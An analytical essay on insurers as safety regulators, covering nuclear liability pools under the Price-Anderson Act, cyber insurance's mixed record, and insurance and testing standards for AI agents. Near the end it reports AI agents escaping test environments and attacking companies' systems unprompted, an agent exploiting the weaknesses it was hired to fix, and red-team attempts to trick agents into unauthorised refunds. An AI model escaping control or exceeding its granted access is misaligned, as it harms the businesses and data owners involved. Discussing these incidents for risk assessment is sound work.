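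The threat of refusal probably prevented more fires than refusal itself. The paper makers, for example, rebuilt to keep their insurance. An owner who didn't rebuild might run the same dangerous mill under another company's policy, which would improve the mutuals' loss rate without reducing the number of fires. Atkinson offered his building plans and lists of reliable equipment free to anyone thinking of joining, so a rejected owner could still find out what to fix.

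## Nuclear insurance pools and plant inspections under the Price-Anderson Act

In the mid-1950s, when electricity companies were planning the first commercial nuclear reactors, American insurers had no accident record comparable to the decades of mill fires that Factory Mutual's engineers could learn from. A bad accident might spread radioactive material over towns and farmland, and nobody knew how likely that was or what it would cost. The electricity companies were wary of the technology because only the federal government had handled it until then and a failure could bankrupt them.

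*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains why nuclear insurers couldn't set premiums in the usual way. Car insurers see enough moderate accidents to calculate premiums from past claims, but there were few reactors, and the accident that mattered most was rare and enormous. Nuclear insurers had to set premiums by judgement, and they still do.

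In 1956 insurers formed pools, in which many companies each took a share of every policy. The pools offered $60 million of liability cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. Members agreed to insure reactors only through the pools, because insurers had lost money on earlier pools that members used for risks they didn't want to keep. The agreement also kept rivals from undercutting the pool after it had paid for inspections.

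The liability pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), had 23 member companies in 2019. Each promises to pay only its own share of a loss, so the others don't have to pay a failed member's share.

### The 1957 Act and its later changes

The $60 million available in private insurance would not have covered a catastrophe, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The Act required reactor operators to buy the private insurance and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. It capped total liability for one accident at the sum, $560 million.

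The Act and the pool's policies also direct all claims to the plant operator, an arrangement called channelling. The operator's policy covers anyone else who may have helped cause the accident, except the federal government. Without channelling, one accident could lead to claims under the separate policies of the operator, the builder and dozens of suppliers. Insurers would offer less cover to each because they would fear having to pay on many policies at once, which is known as accumulation risk. But under channelling, a company that supplied a faulty valve would not have to pay for the damage, so it has less reason to be careful.

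After a severe release, operators and their insurers must give up most legal defences. Victims have to show that radioactive material from the plant harmed them, but not that anyone was negligent. The pool therefore can't save much money after such a release by helping the operator escape blame.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a second layer of coverage. If an accident exhausts the operator's insurance, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the two layers together exceeded $560 million, and the government's promise to pay had effectively ended for large reactors. Insurers were then supplying $160 million, so the maximum charge must have been about $5 million per reactor. That maximum is now about $158 million.

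The insurers' own layer has not grown in the same way. The $60 million they offered in 1957 was worth about $546 million in 2019 prices, more than the $450 million they offered in 2019. They now offer $500 million per site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

Congress extended the Act in 2024, and it now expires on 31 December 2065. After that date the NRC could not bring new reactors into the scheme, but those already in it would stay covered for as long as they operated.

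### Who would pay for a $30 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one large reactor causes $30 billion in damage to the public. The table applies the amounts given by the NRC and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) to this accident.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Liability pool | Limit for the site | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all large reactors | 95 reactors × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
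| Surcharge on the same owners | 5% of the second layer | $0.75 billion |
| No assured source | Whatever remains | About $13.7 billion |

If the pool still divided its risk as it did in 2019, its members would pay about $330 million of the first $500 million and reinsurers would pay the rest. The largest reinsurer in 2019, a mutual that the nuclear utilities own, would pay about $135 million.

The other reactor owners would then pay for an accident they had not caused. A company with twenty reactors would owe about $3.3 billion, including the surcharge. The operator responsible would lose the damaged reactor and pay $165.9 million for it, which is the same charge as for any other reactor and about half of one per cent of the harm to the public.

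The law limits payments to $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so owners would need more than six years to pay the full $158 million. Some might not pay at all. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined reactors owned by limited liability companies, whose parent firms don't normally have to pay their debts. If owners defaulted, ANI would advance up to $30 million, which is little more than one reactor's payment for a year.

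Congress would decide whether to provide the last $13.7 billion. The Act sets out a procedure for considering more compensation but doesn't specify a source of funding. The campaign group Environment America assumes in *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* that taxpayers would pay everything above the cap. But if Congress refused, victims would bear the loss. Homeowners could not claim on ordinary house policies because American property insurers exclude nuclear accidents.

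The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Three reactors released radioactive material. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion.

The Act requires less insurance for small reactors. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would produce 462 megawatts, but because each reactor is below 100 megawatts, the whole plant would need only one liability policy of at most $74 million and would owe nothing to the second layer. The government would pay for damage above the policy until the total reached the old limit of $560 million. The Congressional Research Service reported in early 2025 that the NRC was studying higher requirements. Without them, a plant's owner could greatly reduce the insurers' stake in its safety by choosing several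 small reactors instead of one large one.

### The utilities' mutual and their safety institute

ANI insures against harm to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that reinsures part of ANI's risk, covers most damage to the plants themselves. ANI stopped selling property insurance directly to nuclear plants in the late 1990s, and NEIL took over. In its mission statement, NEIL (2025) promises to keep enough money to pay for two losses at the policy limit.

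The NRC requires utilities to carry at least $1.06 billion of this property insurance at each reactor site, so that the operator can afford to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor. NEIL is the only company that sells it.

The utilities also run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice, but it doesn't sell insurance. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility that left could lose the property insurance its federal licence requires.

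This gives NEIL more power than the boiler insurers had, since an owner they refused to cover could often keep running the boiler. But INPO's members pay for the inspections and own the insurer that requires membership. The rule works only if utilities are willing to enforce it against one another, and they have good reason to be, because each would have to help pay for a catastrophe at another's plant.

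### What the insurers inspect

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) visit the plants it insures. According to ANI's *Engineering*, they examine reactor operations, fire protection, emergency plans and the transport of radioactive material. Radiation safety specialists check how plants protect their workers and what the plants release into air and water. ANI also reviews designs for new reactors. In *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), the insurance broker WTW interviews Seth Breitmaier, who directs part of that engineering work.

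In *Engineering for Safety*, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) describes these visits as a supplement to inspections by the NRC and INPO, and says it keeps in touch with both to avoid repeating their work. ANI has some reason to look at things that matter less to a regulator. A plant that keeps its routine releases below the legal limit has satisfied the NRC, but its neighbours can still sue, and ANI would have to pay for the defence even if the suit failed.

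Inspectors can't calculate how much each fault adds to the expected loss. In *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, ANI staff describe their method as mainly qualitative. The method helps them decide where to look in an industry with too few claims for statistical analysis.

The findings affect premiums, but the reactor's size and location usually matter most, because a big reactor near a city could harm more people and property. An operator can do very little about either once the plant is running. ANI then adds a charge or gives a credit based on how the plant's operating record compares with those of the other reactors it insures.

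An unresolved inspection finding can raise a nuclear plant's insurance premiums. In 2015 ANI recommended that Sequoyah, one of three nuclear plants run by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, regularly monitor a drain that shows whether its used-fuel pool is leaking. Six years later ANI found that the plant had made no progress. A TVA insurance employee told auditors that an open recommendation generally added $40,000 to $90,000 a year to premiums, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Groundwater at TVA Nuclear Plants* (2022).

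The penalty for ignoring the insurer for a year would be a noticeable part of an average site premium of about $1.5 million, but tiny compared with a reactor's income. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would bring in $40,000 an hour, so the penalty would equal one or two hours of sales.

In 2015, ANI also asked TVA's Watts Bar plant to start inspecting the inside of its refuelling water tanks. The open recommendation counted against the plant's rating in 2020. ANI later stopped counting it, which lowered the plant's charge, after TVA had engaged more with the insurer and sent further responses. The tanks had still not been inspected, and plant staff did not expect to do the work until after 2025.

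The auditors reviewed 120 findings and recommendations from ANI, other industry bodies, consultants and TVA's own staff. The two oldest still open came from ANI. TVA began correcting the monitoring at Sequoyah after its inspector general complained, so a public auditor seems to have prompted the change when the higher premium had not. The premium might have mattered more to a privately owned utility.

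### Who keeps the savings from fewer claims

ANI puts about 75% of each liability premium, or about $1.1 million for a site paying $1.5 million, into a reserve that it can use only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years it refunds part of that money, depending on the whole industry's claims. Reactor owners and ANI's other customers got back 92% of the reserve premiums they had paid in 2008, but only 21.5% of those from 1989.

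This makes ANI resemble a mutual in one respect, even though outside insurers own it. When the industry has fewer claims, most of the saving goes to ANI's customers. The insurers still gain from a large reserve, because they keep its investment income, and they would lose their own money in a catastrophe. But they gain less from preventing a small claim than an ordinary stock insurer would.

The other quarter of the premium pays for engineering, administration, state taxes, brokers' commissions and profit. In 2017 that came to about $27 million for the whole industry. If ANI had spent all of it on inspections, it would have had less than $500,000 for each of roughly sixty reactor sites. Hartford Steam Boiler spent a larger share of its premiums on inspection and related costs, and its inspectors were often the only outsiders who examined a boiler.

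### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living nearby to leave. Within 24 hours the insurers had opened a claims office, where they gave families money for food and lodging. They asked people to return what they didn't use, and got back several thousand dollars.

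The pools also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The total cost was about $71 million, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million in legal and other expenses. The pools had $140 million available for the accident, so they never needed the second layer, and no American nuclear accident has required it since.

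Cleaning up the damaged reactor took some twelve years and cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the liability insurers paid. Operators already had good reason to fear an accident that ruined the reactor, even if it did little harm outside the plant. After the accident, the NRC issued its rule on property insurance for clean-up.

The founding of INPO changed inspection the most. ANI's concerns differed in part from INPO's. A symposium paper, *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980), describes periodic inspections meant to protect the pools' money from claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation. Injury lawsuits multiplied after 1979, partly because of publicity about Three Mile Island and partly because a jury in another case awarded punitive damages against the nuclear fuel company Kerr-McGee.

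ANI spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, and roughly $371 million of that went to legal and other expenses. Ten class actions accounted for $291 million. ANI says that most of the class actions had no legal basis, and it has found no relationship between the amount of radiation in a case and the cost of defending it. If that is right, much of ANI's spending depends on who sues, and safer reactors would not necessarily change that.

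### A successful precedent or a subsidy

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) calls the nuclear scheme a successful precedent and proposes a version for AI. He argues that rare, catastrophic risks give insurers strong reasons to model accidents, inspect plants, fund research and lobby for stricter regulation. These insurers have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they also avoid the competition that discourages other insurers from paying for safety.

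His evidence includes ANI's inspections and NEIL's membership rule. He also cites a case from Joseph Rees's history of INPO in which managers at one utility ignored the institute's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The case is strong evidence of INPO's power, but the threat came from the board and the regulator rather than from a higher premium.

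Critics focus on the liability cap. In 2002, economist Anthony Heyes argued that the Act had largely freed individual operators from liability for damage outside their plants. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, adds that pooling leaves operators with no reason to consider the financial cost of hazards specific to their own plants.

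ANI bases premiums for the first layer partly on risk, charging more for reactors near large populations and considering local earthquakes and weather. But it charged every reactor the same $30,000 for the second layer in 2019, and after an accident a reactor on a geological fault would pay no more than one on stable ground. Only about 3% of the money available under the cap comes from the layer with risk-based premiums.

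Trout answers that companies can never pay more than they own, so liability has a limit even without a cap. He thinks lawmakers can improve on this by setting the cap well above what a company could pay and requiring the company to buy insurance. He also argues that unlimited cover would be too expensive and that, beyond some point, a higher cap would reduce activity without making anyone more careful.

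If a utility with one reactor and $5 billion in assets caused a $30 billion accident without the Act or any insurance, it would lose all its assets and the victims would get at most $5 billion. Under the Act, they could get $16.3 billion, more than three times as much, but the utility would contribute only $166 million to their claims, about 97% less. Trout is right that the scheme provides more money than an uninsured company could, but the critics are also right that it weakens the operator's direct financial reason to protect the public.

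Other reactor owners bear most of the cost that the utility avoids, so the scheme keeps operators careful only if those owners watch the utility closely. They have far more to lose than the members of a large fire mutual, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives them a way to monitor the utility.

The Act has cost taxpayers very little, as its supporters point out, but a government promise can be valuable to an industry even if nobody has yet needed it. If the chance of the $30 billion accident is one in 10,000 a year across all reactors, the expected loss above the cap is about $1.4 million a year, or roughly $14,000 per reactor. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is ten times higher. Larger accidents would raise it further, and a private insurer would charge more than the expected loss because it would have to hold capital for a disaster. There have been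 too few accidents to tell which estimate is right, so the size of the subsidy is uncertain.

### How much credit insurers deserve

No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, but that record provides little evidence of whether insurers made reactors safer. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of an accident that damages a reactor's core at 0.05 over ten years, apparently for all American reactors combined. On that estimate, the chance of forty years without such an accident was about 81%. If the risk had been twice as high, the chance would still have been about 66%. The most likely result was therefore no accident, whether insurers had halved the risk or had no effect on it.

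The insurers' effect on safety is also hard to separate from other influences, because there is no good comparison group. Every large American reactor has had the same federal regulator, the same liability pool and, since 1979, the same safety institute. The NRC can refuse a licence or order changes, and it tightened its rules after both Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel 2023) presents evidence that insurance premiums are connected to measures of nuclear safety. Gudgel's earlier dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), concluded that insurance can make companies that use new technologies safer. But ANI lowers premiums for plants with good operating records, so premiums and safety would be connected even if no operator had ever changed anything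 to get a discount.

The NRC's report to Congress is favourable to the insurers, but ANI supplied much of its section on insurance. The report gives good evidence that the pool has provided cover reliably. The pool's coverage limit rose after Three Mile Island, for example, and again after the September 2001 terrorist attacks, when other insurers were withdrawing from many risks. Reliable cover helps victims, but it isn't evidence that accidents became less likely.

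NEIL's rule requiring INPO membership is the insurance measure most likely to have reduced serious accidents, because it keeps every operator under inspection by its peers. But the utilities might have cooperated without it, since Three Mile Island had damaged public trust in all of them, and each knew that another operator's accident could bring stricter regulation to its own plants.

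## Cyber insurance and its mixed record on security

American nuclear insurers send engineers to about sixty reactor sites, but cyber insurers, which had about 4.7 million policies in force in the United States in 2025, seldom inspect anyone. The average premium was $2,287 for a primary cyber policy and $151 for cyber cover added to another policy, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). Sending an engineer would use up much of the first premium and cost more than the second.

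Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI because both cover failures of software that changes quickly. It is also the precedent sceptics cite most.

### What the policies cover

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to report thefts of residents' personal data. People who learned of the thefts began to sue, and insurers then offered to pay for the lawsuits. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study put a company's average legal costs after a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims (cited in Schwarcz and Wolff, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025).

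Policies now cover much more. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper for international bank and insurance supervisors, describes the usual terms. If criminals use ransomware to lock a company's files and demand payment, the company can claim for investigators, data recovery, income lost while its systems were down and often the ransom itself. The insurer also pays if customers sue over stolen data. Policies commonly exclude war, attacks by foreign states and failures of shared infrastructure such as the electricity grid.

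For years insurers also covered cyberattacks without meaning to. About 85% of insured losses from NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017, came through property policies that neither included nor excluded such attacks. Property insurers had to pay for a hazard they'd had no reason to ask customers about. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, told its members to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses.

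Insurance still covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, by one estimate that Currat and colleagues cite. This gives insurers less reason to fund research that would make computers safer in general, because most of the savings would go to businesses without a policy.

### Questionnaires and scans

An applicant for cyber insurance usually fills in a long questionnaire about whether the company encrypts its data, updates its software regularly and uses multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The underwriter often has to rely on these answers, whereas a boiler inspector could look for cracks himself. Even an honest answer can hide a weakness. In an example from Schwarcz and Wolff, a company uses multi-factor login but forgets to switch it on for some old accounts.

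Because insurers learned so little from the answers, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a year on a safeguard that reduces its expected claims by $15,000. The safeguard saves more than it costs, but the company's premium stays the same, so the insurer keeps the whole $15,000. The company benefits only if the safeguard also prevents losses that its policy doesn't cover.

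Insurers have since added outside scans, in which software checks a company's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. A scan is cheap enough for a small policy, and the insurer can repeat it throughout the year. Trout thinks cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem this way, with help from cloud computing companies that already hold much of the data. Google, for example, can check a customer's cloud setup against published security benchmarks and send the results to selected insurers. But an outside scan can't show whether a company's backups work or whether its staff would fall for a fraudulent email. Google also sells the service the customer depends on, so it has little reason to look for its own faults.

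### Ransomware and the rise in prices

In 2017 American cyber insurers spent only 32.4% of premiums on claims and related legal costs (their loss ratio), according to Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges*. Cover was cheap by later standards and conditions were loose. With profits that high, an insurer had more to lose if a demanding assessment drove a customer away than if it accepted one with poor security.

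Then ransomware claims surged. The average payment on a closed stand-alone cyber claim rose from $145,000 in 2019 to $358,000 in 2020, according to the rating agency Fitch, cited in Insurance Journal's *Cyber Insurers Hike Rates But Worry About Pricing Long-Term As Losses Mount* (2021). Stand-alone policies had a loss ratio of 73% in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years.

The table shows the ratio for stand-alone and packaged cover combined. The early figures come from the broker Aon and the later ones from AM Best, which rates insurers' finances. The figures are reported in *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022*, AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* and Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

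| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | Aon |
| 2019 | 44.9% | Aon |
| 2020 | 67% | Aon |
| 2021 | About 66% | AM Best |
| 2022 | 43% to 48%, depending on policy type | AM Best |
| 2024 | Below 50% | AM Best |
| 2025 | 53% | AM Best |

Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums and lowered the limits on ransomware cover. They also began to require safeguards, including multi-factor login and endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. AM Best credited the recovery in 2022 to higher prices, tighter underwriting and a drop in ransomware attacks.

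The higher prices were more than enough to explain the recovery. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, gives total premiums and the number of policies for insurers based in the United States. These figures work out to an average premium of $685 in 2020 and $1,856 in 2022. If claims per policy had stayed the same, that increase would have cut the loss ratio from 67% to about 25%. The ratio fell only to the mid-40s, which implies that losses per policy rose from roughly $460 to $840.

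This calculation is rough, because part of each year's premium pays for cover in the next year and customers' policies may have changed. But it means the recovery in the loss ratio is not evidence that the new safeguards reduced losses, though losses might have risen further without them.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security called experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for them and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Ben-Shahar and Logue made a similar case for insurance in general that year.

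Schwarcz and Wolff argued in August 2025 that these hopes had not been met. Their first reason is that insurers lacked data. Companies had to report stolen personal data by law, but until recently they rarely had to report ransomware or espionage, and most victims preferred to keep quiet. Attackers also changed their methods as companies improved their defences, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's, and the ransomware losses took insurers by surprise.

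Insurers could have made up for some of the missing data by inspecting each customer more closely. But most lacked the expertise, and an insurer that asked for more information could lose the sale to a competitor with a shorter application form. Most therefore kept setting prices by revenue and industry.

Insurers also struggled to learn from the claims they paid. After a breach, an insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because people suing the company could obtain the report and use it in court. Leaving out those details can reduce the cost of the lawsuit, but the insurer then doesn't know which safeguards to require the following year. Trout, who disagrees with much of the rest of the argument, accepts this part and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their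 findings even with the breached company.

Finally, many customers rely on the same few products, such as Windows or Amazon's cloud service, so there is a serious risk that one failure will lead to many claims at once, known as accumulation risk. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some catastrophes. Those limits protect the insurer, but they also reduce what it stands to lose from a customer's poor security.

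A study of which safeguards work would face the same funding problem as a test of faulty wiring. Chubb, the largest American cyber insurer, had 7.9% of the domestic market in 2024. If a $1 million study saved all the insurers $10 million, Chubb would save $790,000, less than the study cost. Large reinsurers are better placed to pay, since they take on about half or more of the world's cyber premiums and see claims from many insurers. Some major insurers have also set up a joint body, CyberAcuView, to collect data.

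Schwarcz and Wolff explain convincingly why insurers found it hard to improve security. Their conclusion that insurers did little to improve it is less well supported, because they infer it mainly from how insurers work. Testing that conclusion would require comparing breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones.

### Did the required safeguards work?

Trout points out that cyber insurers eventually agreed on some requirements, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. He takes this as a sign that some safeguards stay useful even when attackers adapt. The agreement shows that competing insurers can converge on a standard, but they could have done so without knowing how many claims these safeguards prevent.

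Chubb's own claims report, which Currat and colleagues summarise, offers some encouragement. It tracks claims per 100 policies from 2020 to 2025 for small, medium and large American companies. Claims have levelled off or fallen in some groups, though their average cost has risen sharply for large companies. Currat and colleagues credit better security for containing the number of claims. But the figures group customers by size, not by safeguards, so Chubb might have got the same result by turning away risky applicants.

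The regulators' figures look worse, with claims reported to US-based insurers rising by almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000, while the number of policies hardly changed. Claim counts are also a poor measure of harm, because insurers closed 28,555 claims without paying anything and only 9,941 with a payment.

A fairer test of multi-factor login would compare claims from similar companies with and without it. That is harder now because insurers require it, so few of their customers lack it. The best opportunity was probably when insurers introduced the requirement. A company that renewed its policy in January would have had to comply months before one that renewed in December, and researchers could compare their claims from the months in between.

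Currat and colleagues mention studies that found cyber insurance can improve customers' security practices. The studies were cited by the Geneva Association, which insurance companies fund. Better practices should prevent some attacks, but such studies have to account for the fact that careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance. In Britain, some insurers give discounts to companies certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme. A discount is evidence that an insurer expects fewer claims from certified companies, but it doesn't establish that certification made them safer.

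Paying a ransom can also reduce an insurer's losses while harming other companies. Suppose a factory loses $100,000 for each day its computers are locked, and restoring them from backups would take ten days. Paying a $300,000 ransom would get it running in two days. The insurer would spend $500,000 instead of $1 million, but the criminals would have $300,000 to spend on attacking someone else, probably another insurer's customer.

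Coalition, a cyber insurer, reported that a record 86% of affected businesses refused to pay a ransom in 2025. Aon's American clients paid 77% less on average in 2024 than the year before, which the NAIC report attributes to better safeguards and negotiation. A company with working backups can refuse more easily, so an insurer that requires them may also help people outside the policy. However, Currat and colleagues report that ransom payment rates are rising.

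### What falling prices do to standards

Cyber insurance has been getting cheaper again. Worldwide prices have fallen 22% from their peak in mid-2022, according to figures from the broker Howden in the NAIC report. In the United States, prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, and the loss ratio in 2025 was above 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge.

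Price cuts alone could produce a rise of that size. A 22% cut would raise a loss ratio from 43% to 55% even if claims stayed the same. But claims from third parties, such as customers suing over stolen data, also rose by about 30% in 2025. These claims take longer to settle, so insurers won't know for some time whether they charged enough.

Competition may also affect the safeguards that insurers require. Cyber insurers have no agreement like the one that let fire insurers charge extra for bad wiring without losing customers. In 2021 most of them had similar losses and tightened their conditions at about the same time, so a company without multi-factor login could find few insurers willing to cover it. When insurers are competing for customers, such a company can more easily find one that will overlook the missing safeguard.

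AM Best measures prices and claims, so its figures can't show whether insurers have relaxed their security requirements. Insurers will probably keep requiring multi-factor login because it is cheap and customers are used to it. They would find it harder to keep demanding an expensive assessment that their competitors had dropped.

### Which parts of the argument apply to AI?

Data on AI incidents is also scarce, since companies don't have to report most of them. If a criminal uses AI to create an attack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. But Trout argues that insurers can produce much of the data themselves by red-teaming AI systems, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. This is cheap, unlike stress-testing a nuclear plant.

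Such results go out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents that could handle a one-hour task at the start of a one-year policy could handle an eight-hour task by renewal. A yearly test would miss most of that change. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many AI failures are accidents, which should be easier to predict than attacks by intelligent opponents, but they think the speed of development cancels most of this advantage.

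They also argue that AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary computer networks, and that experts disagree about how to secure AI. As evidence they cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. This could equally support the opposite conclusion, because access controls are a basic safeguard that an insurer could require immediately. Estimating how much they would help requires knowing what share of companies without a breach also lacked them.

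The crude pricing of cyber insurance has already carried over to AI coverage. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a technology company can buy ordinary professional liability insurance with an added AI clause, at a price based on its revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims. The insurer does not evaluate how the AI behaves.

Trout thinks even this would do some good, because a company that uses more AI would pay more. Premiums would then discourage reckless expansion even if they didn't reward care. That works only if premiums rise with AI use. If they depend on revenue and staff numbers, a company could hand half its work to AI agents and pay the same, or less if it cut staff.

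The problem with lawyers applies to AI in much the same way, because records of a failed safety test could also end up in court. Trout and his opponents would both address it by legally requiring companies to disclose more. Schwarcz and Wolff note that Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's law on stolen data. They want governments to start much sooner with AI, and to require audits and tests as well as incident reports.

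### When an AI agent causes the breach

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies' systems without direct human instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage, but they raised questions about what cyber insurance covers. Most policies assume a security event, such as someone gaining access without permission, but an agent may already have permission.

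Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on interviews with eight executives, gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the network and exposes private data. There is no hacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

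Most insurers were clarifying their policies instead of adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident. Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions, especially for losses that a single AI model causes at many companies. Insurers might also say that an AI agent's costly decision isn't a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. A cyber insurer that did this would have no financial reason to check whether its customers' agents make good decisions.

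Even an insurer that covered such losses could not rely on its existing checklist. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes Erin Kenneally's review of 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Kenneally, who runs a company that plans to sell AI risk evidence to underwriters, judged whether a standard cyber safeguard would plausibly have prevented or greatly reduced the harm in each case. She found none that applied in 329 cases (about 92%) and partial help in the other 28.

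The safeguards were irrelevant to most of these incidents, so the figure does not mean that they failed 92% of the time. When a lawyer files a court document with citations invented by a chatbot, nobody has broken into a system, so multi-factor login would make no difference. The incidents came from public databases, not insurance claims, and the percentage gives a trivial error the same weight as a death. Kenneally also did the classification herself, and her company would benefit if underwriters accepted it.

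Her main point is still persuasive because it doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Multi-factor login can verify who is using a system, and endpoint detection can spot malicious software, but neither can show whether an agent with proper access is about to make a bad decision. An insurer would therefore have to test the agent's behaviour directly.

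## AIUC-1: a standard, an audit and an insurance policy for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, tests how AI agents behave and helps their developers get insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, lists the safeguards an agent should have. A developer whose agent meets the standard gets a certificate and can then buy cover for some of the agent's mistakes. AIUC's founders named UL as one of their models in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

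### Founders and investors

Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani founded AIUC in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an entry in Preqin's database of private companies. Kvist had been the first product employee at the AI developer Anthropic. He sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to *AIUC*, a page by Emergence Capital, which invested in the start-up. Dattani had advised insurers at the consultancy McKinsey and then helped run METR, a non-profit that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

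AIUC announced its first $15 million of funding in July 2025. The venture fund NFDG led the round, and the other main investors included Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Labenz, who hosts the podcast, also invested. The company had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a short commentary that cites an interview with Kvist.

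None of the investors Goldman lists is an insurance company. The fire insurers who set up UL expected to get their money back through fewer fires, whereas AIUC's investors will get theirs back only if the company grows, so it has to sell a lot of certificates and policies.

Kvist's prediction of a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030 is hard to believe. Trout and colleagues cite forecasts that agents will be producing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic value by then, and businesses won't spend about as much on insuring agents as they gain from using them.

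### What the standard requires

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's guide, lists 49 requirements in six areas. The list changes, because AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 9 | Detect inputs designed to trick the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful output, such as high-risk advice |
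| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations (false statements the AI makes up) |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs that can explain an incident |
| Society | 2 | Guard against the use of the agent in cyberattacks |

Five of the 49 requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. The experts look for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, other high-risk output, hallucinations and misuse of tools. Most of the accountability requirements concern plans, policies and records.

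The example of an agent that issues refunds shows how the requirements fit together. It comes from *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. The danger is that someone talks the agent into giving a refund it shouldn't. Under requirement D003, the developer restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the size or number of its transactions and records every use of a tool. The developer can also have a person approve sensitive actions, but AIUC treats this as a supplement.

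Under requirement D004, testers then attack those defences by trying to make the agent issue unauthorised refunds, open restricted data or make decisions it has no authority to make. According to myctrl.tools, which reproduces the requirement's wording, D004 is mandatory, and the developer must keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence.

The transaction limit may be more useful to an insurer than the test. If the agent can give no more than 50 refunds a day of up to $200 each, it can lose at most $10,000 a day, however easily people fool it. The insurer can calculate this maximum without knowing how often the agent fails, but it still needs to know that the limit works and how many days the losses could go unnoticed.

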